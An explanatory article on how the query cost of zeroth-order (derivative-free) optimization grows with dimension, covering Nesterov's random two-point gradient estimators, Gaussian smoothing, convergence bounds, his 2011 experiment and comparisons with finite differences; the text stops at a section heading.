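# How the cost of zeroth-order optimization depends on dimension

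## What is zeroth-order optimization, and how is its cost counted?

Zeroth-order optimization minimizes a function using only the function's values at points the method chooses. The name comes from treating the value as the derivative of order zero and the gradient, the vector of slopes along each variable, as the derivative of order one. A first-order method receives the gradient at every point it queries, which gives it the downhill direction, while a zeroth-order method has to find that direction by trial. Zeroth-order optimization is also often called "derivative-free", "gradient-free" or "black-box" optimization.

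Kiefer and Wolfowitz published a zeroth-order method in 1952, Hooke and Jeeves in 1961, and Nelder and Mead in 1965. For decades, there was almost no theory of how the cost of such methods grows with the dimension d, the number of variables, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work by Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026). Nesterov supplied much of that theory in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011; journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny, 2017). Its main result was that random search from function values usually needs at most d times as many iterations as the corresponding gradient method. With a million variables, a factor of d would increase one minute of computing to almost two years.

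### Why do without the gradient?

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from function values is to change each variable slightly, one at a time, and measure how much the value changes. This takes d + 1 evaluations for d variables, so a single gradient estimate for a million variables takes 1,000,001 evaluations.

If a program computes the function from elementary operations, reverse-mode automatic differentiation can find the gradient with far less computation. It runs the program forward once and stores every intermediate result. It then goes through the operations in reverse order, using the chain rule to compute how strongly the final output depends on each intermediate result. The backward pass handles each operation once, so the whole gradient takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one function value, whatever d is. For example, computing the product of d variables takes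 d − 1 multiplications. Computing its d partial derivatives separately takes on the order of d² operations, while the backward pass takes on the order of d. Nesterov puts the multiple at four or less. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a ceiling of six and a typical value between two and three; the constant depends on what counts as an operation. Neural network training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation.

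The discovery reduced the work from a million evaluations to four, and Nesterov wrote that it seemed to have "destroyed the last arguments" for derivative-free optimization. The field nearly dropped out of computational practice. It came back because this way of computing gradients isn't always possible. Someone must have the program's source code and be able to change it, and many applied fields depend on old simulation software that outputs values and that nobody can afford to rewrite. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-free optimization methods*, survey a large literature on such problems in science and engineering. If the value comes from a physical measurement, there are no program operations to go back through. Other objectives have no useful gradient. *GRZO* (2026) gives the example of a language model's accuracy, which stays flat under tiny changes to the model and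 then jumps when one answer flips from wrong to right.

The backward pass also requires enough memory to store intermediate results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced MeZO, a zeroth-order method for adapting large language models, and reported a twelvefold memory saving on OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. However, MeZO needed many more training steps. *AGZO* (2026) reports a smaller memory saving for MeZO over first-order methods, a factor of about four. Nesterov also listed the programmer's time as a reason to avoid gradients, but this reason is weaker now that software libraries construct the backward pass automatically.

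Finally, the owner of a function may withhold the gradient. For example, a company may let users submit images to its classifier and receive scores, without giving them access to the network.

### Which functions?

No method is guaranteed to work on an arbitrary function, whose minimum could lie in a hole too narrow to find. Theorems therefore assume that the function belongs to a particular class, and four properties define most of these classes. In the formulas below, x and y are any two points, ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between them, and ∇f(x) is the gradient at x.

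- Convex: f((1 − γ)x + γy) ≤ (1 − γ)f(x) + γf(y) for every γ between 0 and 1. The graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The function x² is convex. On a convex function every local minimum is a global one.
- G-Lipschitz: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ G‖x − y‖. The slope never exceeds G. The function |x| has G = 1, and its kink at zero does no harm.
- L-smooth: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. The gradient changes gradually. The function x² has L = 2, while |x| is not smooth for any L, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.
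- λ-strongly convex: f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (λ/2)‖y − x‖², where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The function curves upward at least as fast as a parabola. For x² this holds with λ = 2. The function x⁴ is convex but fails the test, since it is too flat near zero.

A bound that doesn't explicitly include d can still depend on dimension through its constants. For example, the Lipschitz constant of |x₁| + … + |x_d| is √d. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) gives this warning about the results that people call dimension-free.

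### What gradient methods achieve

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin worked out the usual way of counting in the 1970s. It counts how many times a method submits a point and receives an answer, no matter how much the method computes in between. For gradient methods this is a fair proxy for running time, because computing the gradient is usually the slowest part of a step.

The basic bound for convex G-Lipschitz functions takes a few lines. Let x* be the minimizer, R the distance from the starting point to x*, and ε the error one is willing to accept, that is, the gap between the value reached and the minimum. At each step the method moves from x_k to x_k − hg_k, where h is the step size and g_k is the gradient (at a kink, a subgradient: the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph there and stays below it). Expanding the square gives

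‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² = ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2h⟨g_k, x_k − x*⟩ + h²‖g_k‖².

By convexity, the inner product is at least f(x_k) − f(x*), the current error. The last term is at most h²G². The squared distance starts at R² and cannot fall below zero, so summing over k steps shows that the average error is at most R²/(2hk) + hG²/2. The step size h = R/(G√k) balances the two terms and gives a bound of GR/√k, which drops to ε after G²R²/ε² steps. This number of steps does not depend on the dimension. The dimension will enter through the term h²‖g_k‖² when a random estimate made from function values replaces g_k, because the estimate's expected squared length is much larger.

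Smoothness helps because the gradient shrinks near the minimum, so the method can afford long steps. Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983 does better still by taking the gradient at a point extrapolated along the previous move. Up to small constant factors, the baselines for convex functions are these:

| Functions | First-order method | Error after k steps | Steps for error ε | Steps if G = L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01 |
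|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | subgradient descent | GR/√k | G²R²/ε² | 10,000 |
| Smooth | gradient descent | LR²/k | LR²/ε | 100 |
| Smooth | accelerated gradient descent | LR²/k² | √(LR²/ε) | 10 |

For functions that are both smooth and strongly convex, the number of steps grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Gradient descent needs about (L/λ) log(LR²/ε) steps, and acceleration replaces L/λ with its square root.

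There are also first-order methods whose cost does contain d. The center-of-gravity method needs about d log(1/ε) gradients for Lipschitz functions, which is excellent for ten variables and a demanding ε. For a million variables and ε = 0.01 it means several million gradients where subgradient descent uses 10,000. (Nobody knows how to carry out its steps efficiently in general, either.)

### Rates and queries

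Some papers state a convergence rate, which is the error after k steps. Others state a query complexity, which is the number of function evaluations needed to reach error ε. The same result can look quite different in the two forms. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) proved a rate of order GR√d/√k for a method that evaluates two function values per step, which is √d times worse than the rate with gradients. Setting this rate equal to ε and solving for k gives a number of steps of order dG²R²/ε², so the factor of √d in the convergence rate becomes a factor of d in the query complexity.

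Suppose G = R = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants. With gradients, the error is 1/√k, which reaches 0.1 at k = 100. With pairs of function values, the error is 100/√k, which reaches 0.1 only at k = 1,000,000. An error 100 times larger after the same number of steps therefore means 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Each step uses two evaluations, so the method makes two million queries.

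Nesterov's accelerated zeroth-order method has an error of order d²LR²/k². Setting this error to ε and solving for k gives d√(LR²/ε), so the dependence on dimension drops from d² to d. Gasnikov and colleagues warn that readers of complexity tables easily mistake d²/k² for d/k².

### Three kinds of feedback

So far "function value" has meant one thing. In practice it means at least three, and the theorems differ accordingly.

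If function values are exact, each query returns the true f(x), so repeating a query gives the same number. A deterministic simulation of an aircraft wing behaves this way, up to rounding.

A shared-noise pair consists of two values from the same random sample of the function. MeZO, for example, runs the language model twice, with slightly different parameters, on one small batch of training examples. The batch may be unusually hard, but it is equally hard both times. Suppose the true losses at the two points are 5.00 and 4.99, and the batch adds 0.30 to each. The measured losses are then 5.30 and 5.29, and their difference is still 0.01. A real batch also distorts the slope somewhat, so the noise rarely cancels this completely. Simulation researchers get the same effect by reusing a random seed, and call the technique common random numbers.

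With independent noise, each value has its own random error. The readings might be 5.30 and 4.79, a difference of 0.51, when the true difference is 0.01. Moving the two points closer together increases the relative error, because the true difference shrinks and the noise does not. *Joint Optimization and Statistical Inference for Zero-th Order Simulation Optimization* (2022) describes a case where independent noise is unavoidable, in which a firm tests two prices on its customers. Getting two readings with the same noise would require the same customer to see both prices in "parallel worlds".

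A bound for one kind of feedback does not in general hold for another. A method's guarantee for shared-noise pairs still holds when the values are exact, because zero noise is a special case, but lower bounds do not carry over in the same way. For example, Duchi and colleagues used noisy linear functions to prove that no method can avoid the factor d with shared-noise pairs. With exact values, d + 1 queries determine a linear function completely, which is enough to compute its minimum over a ball for any ε. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* that the proofs for noisy feedback depend on how slowly a method can tell two functions apart through the noise, so they do not apply when the values are exact.

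### What a bound claims

An upper bound guarantees that one particular method reaches error ε within a stated number of queries on every function in the class. We can prove one by giving a method and analyzing it, as above for subgradient descent.

A lower bound says that for any method, some function in the class requires at least a certain number of queries. Nesterov's standard example for gradient methods is a quadratic function that links each variable only to its neighbours, forming a chain. A method that starts at zero and moves only along gradients it has already received can make at most one more variable nonzero per query. After N queries on a chain of 2N + 1 variables, more than half of the variables are still zero, and the error is at least 3LR²/(32(N + 1)²). Accelerated gradient descent matches this bound up to a constant, so no method of this kind can improve on it by more than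 a constant factor. The argument requires d to be at least 2N + 1, so that the space has enough variables for the chain. A more elaborate construction extends it to other deterministic methods.

A minimax bound puts the two sides together. For each method, take its error after k queries on the worst function in the class; then take the method for which this worst error is smallest. In symbols, with x̂_k for the point that the method returns, the minimax error is

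inf over methods, sup over functions, of E[f(x̂_k) − f(x*)].

The E is the average over the noise and the method's own random choices. Some authors use another criterion, such as Zhang and colleagues, who require error ε with probability at least one half. When a method's upper bound matches a lower bound up to a constant, the minimax error is known up to that constant, and the method is optimal in that sense for that class and kind of feedback.

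A complexity bound describes the worst function, and a particular function may be far easier. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that practitioners are generally advised not to choose an algorithm on complexity bounds alone, and to give more weight to experience with similar problems.

### Attacks on image classifiers

In an adversarial attack on an image classifier, the attacker looks for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. A white-box attacker has the network and computes gradients, but a score-based attacker can only submit images and read the returned scores, so the attack is a zeroth-order optimization problem. The attacker could minimize the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and succeeds once this difference falls below zero. Each query is one submitted image, and the values are exact if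 the same image always gets the same scores. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, black-box attacks rely on the same gradient estimates from pairs of values that Nesterov analyzed. The variables are the colour intensities of the pixels, so d is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and three million for one with a million pixels. A neural network's scores are not a convex function of those intensities, so the convex bounds do not apply directly.

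## Why does estimating a gradient from two function values take d times as many steps?

The estimate that Nesterov analyzed takes two queries, whatever the dimension. The method picks a random direction u and evaluates the function at the current point x and at x + μu, where the smoothing radius μ is a small positive number. It then computes

ĝ = (f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ · u.

The fraction approximates the slope of f along u, and multiplying it by u gives ĝ, a vector with d entries. The method moves from x to x − hĝ, just as gradient descent moves from x to x − h∇f(x). The step goes backwards along u if f rises in that direction and forwards if f falls. This ĝ is the one-sided two-point estimator. The symmetric version divides f(x + μu) − f(x − μu) by 2μ instead.

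Two function values cannot determine d partial derivatives, so a single estimate is usually far from the gradient. The estimate is correct only on average, and it is typically about √d times too long. The method must take shorter steps to compensate, so it needs d times as many.

### Gaussian smoothing

Let u be a standard Gaussian vector, meaning that its d entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Its squared length then averages d. Gaussian smoothing replaces f(x) with the average of f over a cloud of points around x:

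f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)].

In one dimension, for example, smoothing turns x² into x² + μ². Smoothing preserves convexity, and f_μ has a gradient everywhere, even where f has a kink.

The two-point estimator is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of f_μ. To see why, substitute y = x + μu and write the average as an integral over y:

f_μ(x) = C ∫ f(y) exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2μ²)) dy,

where the constant C makes the weights add up to one. Now x appears only in the weight, so we can differentiate f_μ without differentiating f. The gradient of the weight with respect to x is the weight itself times (y − x)/μ², which equals u/μ. Therefore

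∇f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu) u]/μ.

Since u averages to zero, so does f(x)u/μ, and subtracting it leaves the mean unchanged:

∇f_μ(x) = E[(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ · u].

The right-hand side is the mean of ĝ. The symmetric estimator has the same mean, because −u has the same distribution as u. For f(x) = x² in one dimension, ĝ equals 2xu² + μu³. The mean of u² is one and the mean of u³ is zero, so the mean of ĝ is 2x, the correct slope.

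The subtraction greatly affects the size of individual estimates. Suppose f(x) = 5 and μ = 0.001. Without the subtraction, the estimate is roughly 5,000u, even if the function is nearly flat, and it grows without limit as μ shrinks. With the subtraction, the two fives cancel and the size of the estimate depends only on the slope. Nesterov pointed out that Nemirovski and Yudin had used the version without the subtraction, and he attributed the better bounds of 2011 to adding it.

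### How far is the smoothed gradient from the true one?

Smoothing a convex L-smooth function never lowers its value and raises it by at most dLμ²/2. Because the function is L-smooth, f(x + μu) is within Lμ²‖u‖²/2 of the tangent plane at x. Averaged over u, the linear term is zero and ‖u‖² is d, which gives the upper bound.

The method uses the gradient, so the more relevant question is how much smoothing changes that. Nesterov proved in 2011 that

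‖∇f_μ(x) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (μ/2) L (d + 3)^(3/2).

The older bound is very loose in high dimension. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) replaces it with √d·Lμ when function values are exact. The new bound holds because the smoothed gradient is the average of ∇f(x + μu), each of these gradients differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lμ‖u‖, and ‖u‖ averages at most √d. With a million variables, the older bound is about 500 million times Lμ, and the newer one is 1,000 times Lμ.

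The bias is smaller still if the second derivatives also change gradually. Let L₂ be the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Nesterov bounded the bias by (μ²/6)L₂(d + 4)², and Berahas and colleagues reduced the bound to dL₂μ²/2. The function x³ attains the smaller bound in one dimension. Its L₂ is 6, so the bound is 3μ², and smoothing turns the function into x³ + 3μ²x, whose slope is off by exactly that amount. For a quadratic function L₂ is zero, so the estimator has the correct mean for any μ.

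If the function values are exact, shrinking μ therefore makes the bias arbitrarily small. With rounding, each computed value may be wrong by up to η, which can add η/μ to the bias. In double-precision arithmetic, η is roughly 10⁻¹⁶ for values near one. With L = 1 and a million variables, the best μ is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the total bias stays below 10⁻⁶.

As μ goes to zero, ĝ approaches ⟨∇f(x), u⟩u, the exact directional derivative along u multiplied by u. The factor d remains in this limit, so finite-difference error cannot be its cause. A method can also use the limit directly if it has access to the program that computes f. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Dvurechensky, Gorbunov and Gasnikov, 2020) notes that automatic differentiation can compute one directional derivative with as much memory as one function value, without storing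 the intermediate results that the full gradient requires.

### How long is the estimate?

Write g for ∇f(x). The second moment of the estimate, its expected squared length, is

E‖⟨g, u⟩u‖² = E[⟨g, u⟩² ‖u‖²].

A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, so we can rotate the axes until g points along the first one. Then ⟨g, u⟩ = ‖g‖u₁, and the second moment becomes

‖g‖² E[u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)].

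The first product is u₁⁴, which averages 3 for a standard normal variable. Each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, because u₁ and u_i are independent and both have variance one. The total is 3 + (d − 1), so

E‖⟨g, u⟩u‖² = (d + 2)‖g‖².

Nesterov used d + 4 in place of d + 2. That slightly looser constant comes from a general inequality, which also covers directional derivatives at kinks. The difference is negligible for large d.

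With a million variables, the estimate is therefore about 1,000 times longer than the gradient (in the root-mean-square sense), even though its average equals the gradient. Almost all of this length comes from the d − 1 directions perpendicular to g. In each of them, the estimate has a component with mean zero and mean square ‖g‖². These components cancel over many draws, but each individual step still includes them.

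The factor of d also has a geometric explanation. Let s be a random unit vector. The squared cosines of the angles between s and any d perpendicular axes add up to one, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. Projecting the gradient onto the line through s therefore keeps, on average, 1/d of its squared length, which is half in a plane. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical random direction makes an angle of about 88.2 degrees with the gradient, and in a million dimensions about 89.94 degrees. Such a direction is still useful because the function slopes slightly along it, but nearly all of the gradient is perpendicular to it.

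Without some information about the gradient, no rule for drawing the direction s can guarantee capturing more than 1/d of the gradient's squared length on average. Under any rule, the average squared components of s along d perpendicular axes add up to one, so the average is at most 1/d for at least one axis, and the gradient may point along that axis. Drawing s uniformly from all directions achieves 1/d for every gradient, and so does picking one of the d coordinate axes uniformly at random.

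### What this does to one step

Smoothness limits how far the function can rise above its tangent plane. For a step from x to x − hĝ,

f(x − hĝ) ≤ f(x) − h⟨g, ĝ⟩ + (L/2)h²‖ĝ‖².

If ĝ is the true gradient, the right-hand side is lowest at h = 1/L, and the function decreases by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). If ĝ is the random estimate, take averages. The middle term is still −h‖g‖², because the estimate has the right mean, but the last term is d + 2 times larger:

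E f(x − hĝ) ≤ f(x) − h‖g‖² + (L/2)h²(d + 2)‖g‖².

This bound is lowest at h = 1/((d + 2)L), where the guaranteed average decrease is ‖g‖²/(2(d + 2)L). The step size and the guaranteed decrease are both d + 2 times smaller than for gradient descent.

The function f(x) = ‖x‖²/2 is a convenient numerical example because L = 1 and the inequality holds with equality. Its gradient at x is x. At the starting point x = (3, 4) in the plane, f = 12.5 and ‖g‖² = 25. The draw u = (1, 0) gives a slope of 3 and the estimate (3, 0). The draw u = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope and the estimate are both zero and the step leaves x unchanged. The draw u = (1.5, 1.5) gives a slope of 10.5 and the estimate (15.75, 15.75), which is more than four times as long as the gradient. The table also shows a starting point at the same distance from the minimum in 1,000 dimensions.

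| | Gradient descent | Random direction, d = 2 | Random direction, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared length of ĝ | 25 | 100 | 25,050 |
| Best step size | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1,002 |
| Mean decrease in f | 12.5 | 3.125 | 0.0125 |
| Mean value of f after a step of size 1 | 0 | 37.5 | 12,512.5 |

The last row shows why the method can't use the same step size as gradient descent. In 1,000 dimensions, a step of size 1 would raise the average value from 12.5 to more than 12,500.

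One might suspect that the trouble comes from insisting on an unbiased estimate, since a shorter, biased one would allow longer steps. Berahas and colleagues compared the two. The plain projection ⟨g, s⟩s onto a random unit vector is never longer than the gradient, so the method can use the full step size 1/L. However, the mean of this projection is only g/d. Multiplying the projection by d removes the bias and forces the step size down by the same factor, so the method makes essentially the same moves. In both cases the function falls on average by ‖g‖²/(2dL). (The Gaussian version has d + 2 here because the length of u also varies.)

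The second moment of the estimate is proportional to ‖g‖², so the noise vanishes as the gradient does. Nesterov emphasized that this differs from the usual analysis of stochastic gradient methods, which assumes that the second moment stays below some constant. Noise of a constant size stops a method with a fixed step size from settling at the minimum. Because the noise here shrinks, the random method can keep a constant step size and converge at the same kind of rate as gradient descent, only more slowly.

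### The bounds for smooth convex functions

To get from one step to a complete bound, we can reuse the argument for subgradient descent, which follows the squared distance to the minimizer x*. The term h²‖ĝ‖² now has mean h²(d + 2)‖∇f(x_k)‖². A smooth convex function also satisfies ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − f(x*)), which gives

E‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2h(1 − h(d + 2)L)(f(x_k) − f(x*)).

With h = 1/(2(d + 2)L), the factor in the first pair of brackets is one half. Summing over k steps then shows that the average error is at most 2(d + 2)LR²/k. Gradient descent has an error of order LR²/k.

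This calculation assumes exact directional derivatives. Nesterov proved the corresponding theorem for finite differences, using the step size h = 1/(4(d + 4)L). After k steps the average error is at most

4(d + 4)LR²/k + (9/25)μ²(d + 4)²L.

A finite μ requires a smaller step size because the proof separates the slope along u from the curvature error with the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², which introduces a factor of two. The second term is the remaining effect of smoothing, and it stays below ε/2 if μ is at most 5/(3(d + 4)) · √(ε/(2L)). For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, this allows μ ≈ 0.0001, which is far above rounding error. The first term falls to ε/2 after 8(d + 4)LR²/ε steps.

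If the function is also λ-strongly convex, the same step size shrinks the bound on the squared distance to the minimizer by a factor of 1 − λ/(8(d + 4)L) at every step, down to a floor that depends on the smoothing radius μ. This radius has to be √(λ/L) times as large as before. The number of steps is then about 8(d + 4)(L/λ) log(LR²/ε), which still grows only logarithmically in 1/ε.

The accelerated version keeps two sequences of points, x_k and v_k, and estimates the gradient at a point y_k between them. It uses each estimate twice. A short step of size 1/(4(d + 4)L) from y_k gives the next x, and a second step, which becomes longer as the method proceeds, gives the next v. The second step size is proportional to 1/(16(d + 4)²L). (The 2011 paper prints d + 1 there, but its proof needs d + 4.) If one sets the method's starting parameter to L, the error after k steps is at most

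LR²/(1 + k/(8(d + 4)))²,

plus a term that vanishes with μ. For large k this is about 64(d + 4)²LR²/k².

The next table lists the three results, with the constants from the theorems when half of ε is allotted to the smoothing error. The numerical columns use L = R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, with λ = 0.1 in the second row. The first-order figures omit small constant factors.

| Functions | Zeroth-order steps for error ε | Example | First-order steps | Example |
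|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 8(d + 4)LR²/ε | 803,200 | LR²/ε | 100 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | 8(d + 4)(L/λ) log(LR²/ε) | 370,000 | (L/λ) log(LR²/ε) | 46 |
| Smooth, accelerated | 8(d + 4)(√(2LR²/ε) − 1) | 106,000 | √(LR²/ε) | 10 |

Each zeroth-order step takes two queries. In every row, the random method makes as much progress in k steps as its first-order counterpart makes in a number of steps proportional to k/d. The accelerated convergence rate has a factor of d² because replacing k with k/d turns LR²/k² into d²LR²/k².

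Nesterov's 2011 paper, which he wrote alone, already contained these theorems, and Spokoiny joined him for the 2017 journal version. For functions with kinks, the 2011 analysis of finite differences gave a factor of order d² instead of d. The one-step inequality does not require convexity, so it also leads to bounds for reaching a small gradient on nonconvex functions.

### The 2011 experiment

Nesterov tested the methods on a chain-shaped quadratic function,

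f(x) = ½x₁² + ½(x₂ − x₁)² + … + ½(x_d − x_{d−1})² + ½x_d² − x₁,

starting from zero. This is the kind of function that proves the lower bound for gradient methods, so it is a hard case for them. Its smoothness constant is at most 4, and R² is at most (d + 1)/3. The paper measures accuracy relative to LR²/2 and counts the steps of the random methods in blocks of d, so that one block should correspond to a fixed number of gradient steps if the theory is right.

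The simple random method ran 20 times. At the tightest accuracy in the first table, 2⁻¹⁶, it needed 31,055 blocks on average, with a range of 30,883 to 31,178. Gradient descent needed 7,654 steps. The random method used exact directional derivatives in these runs, but finite differences with μ = 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ gave nearly the same average, 31,058 blocks. The results varied little between runs, even though the method moves in random directions, because millions of steps average out most of the randomness.

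The ratio of blocks to gradient steps is 4.06, and it is close to four at nearly all the other accuracies too. Nesterov suggested that the cautious step size was responsible, and a short calculation supports this. The table doesn't state the dimension, but the stated μ follows from the formula 5/(3(d + 4)) · √(ε/(2L)) with ε = 2⁻¹⁶, L = 4 and d = 256. The gradient descent column allows a second check, because on this chain the error after k gradient steps of size 1/4 has a closed form:

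f(x_k) − f(x*) = (1/(d + 1)) Σ cos^(4k+2)(jπ/(2(d + 1))), summed over j = 1, …, d.

With d = 256, this error reaches the required accuracy at k = 7,654, exactly as in the table.

On a quadratic function, the average position of the random method follows gradient descent with the small step size 1/(4(d + 4)L). With d = 256, a block of 256 such steps covers 256/(4 × 260) of an ordinary gradient step, so matching one gradient step should take 4 × 260/256 = 4.0625 blocks. The experiment gave 4.057. A larger step size would have reduced this ratio, and the one-step inequality allows steps almost four times longer when directional derivatives are exact. Nesterov kept the smaller step size because the theorem did not cover larger ones.

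The accelerated method needed 953 blocks to reach the same accuracy of 2⁻¹⁶, about 1/33 as many as the simple method. To reach an accuracy of 2⁻³⁰, it needed 10,790 blocks, again about four times the 2,653 steps that the accelerated gradient method needed.

These smooth tests support the theory well, but they use only one value of d, so they can't directly show how the number of steps grows with d. They also show that the theory's constants are loose. The 31,055 blocks amount to about eight million steps, while the theorem for exact directional derivatives guarantees this accuracy only after 136 million.

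### Estimating every partial derivative instead

The alternative is to estimate the whole gradient by changing one variable at a time, and then take a full step. Forward finite differences do this with d + 1 queries, comparing f(x + μe_i) with f(x) for each coordinate direction e_i. If f is L-smooth and its values are exact, each partial derivative is off by at most Lμ/2, so the error of the whole gradient is at most √d·Lμ/2. Central differences compare f(x + μe_i) with f(x − μe_i), which takes 2d queries and reduces the error to at most √d·L₂μ²/6 when the Hessian is L₂-Lipschitz.

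The error can be negligible for small μ, so gradient descent with finite differences needs about as many steps as ordinary gradient descent, at d + 1 queries per step. The random method uses two queries per step but needs at least d times as many steps, which cancels the reduction in queries per step. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) made this point in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* to argue against the apparent advantage of two-query methods.

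In between, a method can use s perpendicular random directions per step, where s is anything from 1 to d. The projection of the gradient onto these directions keeps s/d of its squared length on average, so the method needs d/s times as many steps as gradient descent, and each step takes s + 1 queries. One gradient step's worth of progress therefore takes

d(s + 1)/s

queries. For d = 1,000 this is 2,000 queries with one direction, 1,100 with ten and 1,001 with all 1,000. Berahas and colleagues proved bounds with this structure for general smooth functions and for strongly convex ones, and concluded in 2026 that the number of directions has virtually no effect on the total number of queries. If anything, the formula slightly favours the complete estimate, because all d directions share the single query at x.

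For the function ‖x‖²/2 in 1,000 dimensions, finite differences find the minimum in one step, up to an error proportional to μ, with 1,001 queries. The random method with its best step size multiplies the average error by 1 − 1/1,002 at each step, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 4,600 steps, or 9,200 queries. On Nesterov's chain, finite differences would have needed 7,654 × 257 queries, or about two million, while the random method with finite differences used about 16 million, eight times as many. The cautious step size accounts for a factor of four, and using two queries per direction accounts for a factor of two.

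Random directions compare much less favorably with coordinate directions if we need an accurate gradient at every step. The variance of one estimate is (d + 1)‖g‖², so the average of N independent estimates has a mean squared error of (d + 1)‖g‖²/N. With N = d, the typical error is still as large as the gradient, although d coordinate directions would determine the gradient almost exactly. This is because independent random directions overlap and cover part of the space poorly. Reducing the typical error to half the length of the gradient takes 4(d + 1) random directions.

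In 2019, Berahas and colleagues bounded the number of directions needed to reach that accuracy with high probability. For d = 1,000 and a 90 percent chance of an error below half the gradient's length, their bound requires about 1.44 million Gaussian directions, compared with 1,000 coordinate directions. Much of this gap comes from loose constants. In the limit of small μ and with exact function values, applying Chebyshev's inequality to the variance above shows that about 40,000 random directions are enough. Berahas and colleagues also proved that the required number grows at least linearly with d, and in their numerical tests random directions were less accurate for the same number of samples. They concluded that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage in standard algorithms such as line search, which tries step sizes until the function decreases enough.

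*Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators* reaches a related result for noisy values.

*Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* (2020) shows that random-perturbation estimates have unbounded worst-case error unless there is a known limit on the gradient's size, because their variance grows with that size. The error bound for coordinate differences does not depend on the gradient's size.

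An optimization method doesn't need an accurate gradient at every step, though. The random method moves after every pair of queries and its errors average out over many steps, so the total number of queries is the fairer measure. In the worst case, the random method and forward differences differ by only a small constant factor in total queries, and the choice between them often depends on other things. With a million variables and a budget of 100,000 queries, forward differences cannot complete even one gradient estimate, while the random method can take 50,000 small steps. Together, those steps are guaranteed to make only about a twentieth of the progress of one gradient step, unless the function curves strongly in just a few directions. In that case, the sum of its curvatures (the trace of the Hessian) can replace dL, which allows much longer steps.

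## Do functions with kinks cost d² or d?

The one-step bound in the previous section requires the function to be smooth. If the gradient changes gradually, a short enough probe measures the slope of a tangent plane, but at a kink there is no tangent plane. Absolute values and maxima produce kinks, and the attacker's objective from the first section contains a maximum because it subtracts the highest score of any other label.

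Subgradient descent needs G²R²/ε² steps on any convex G-Lipschitz function, even one with kinks. Nesterov's 2011 bound for a method that compares two function values was about 4d² times larger. Duchi and colleagues reduced the factor from d² to d log d in 2014, and Shamir's *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2017) reduced it to d. The d² factor came from one estimator and how it was analyzed, not from the problem itself.

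Estimating every partial derivative can also fail at a kink. Take f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| at a point where x₁ = x₂. Increasing either variable by μ raises f by μ, so forward differences give the vector (1, 1). But moving along that vector leaves f unchanged, and every subgradient at that point has the form (t, −t). Random directions avoid this problem on average, because Nesterov proved that for a convex function the average of f′(x, u)u over random directions u is always a subgradient, where f′(x, u) is the slope of f at x in the direction u.

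### Nesterov's two bounds

If the second moment of the estimate is at most S at every step, S replaces G² in the bound for subgradient descent. The error after k steps is then at most R√(S/k), so the method needs at most R²S/ε² steps to reach error ε. Using function values instead of subgradients therefore multiplies the bound on the number of steps by S/G².

With exact directional derivatives, S is at most (d + 4)G². A convex function has a gradient at almost every point, so a method that takes random steps lands on a kink with probability zero, provided it does not start on one. The calculation for smooth functions therefore applies at every step, and the method needs (d + 4)G²R²/ε² steps.

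A finite difference is harder to control, because the segment from x to x + μu can cross a kink even when x is not on one. Nesterov used only the Lipschitz property here. The two values differ by at most Gμ‖u‖, so ‖ĝ‖² is at most G²‖u‖⁴. The average of ‖u‖⁴ is d(d + 2), which Nesterov rounded up to (d + 4)². Smoothing also raises the function by up to Gμ√d, and setting μ = ε/(2G√d) limits this error to half of ε. The resulting number of steps is

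4(d + 4)²G²R²/ε².

For G = R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, subgradient descent needs 10,000 steps. The bound is about 10 million steps with directional derivatives and about 40 billion with finite differences. Shrinking μ lowers the last figure by at most a factor of four, even though the finite difference approaches the directional derivative everywhere except at the kinks. The bound therefore jumps by a factor of about d as soon as μ is positive, which suggests that the analysis is loose somewhere.

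*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Bandit Feedback*, by Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao, introduced methods that use two function values per step in 2010, independently of Nesterov. Duchi and colleagues give the error bound in both this paper and Nesterov's as order GRd/√k, which means order d² steps.

### The norm at zero

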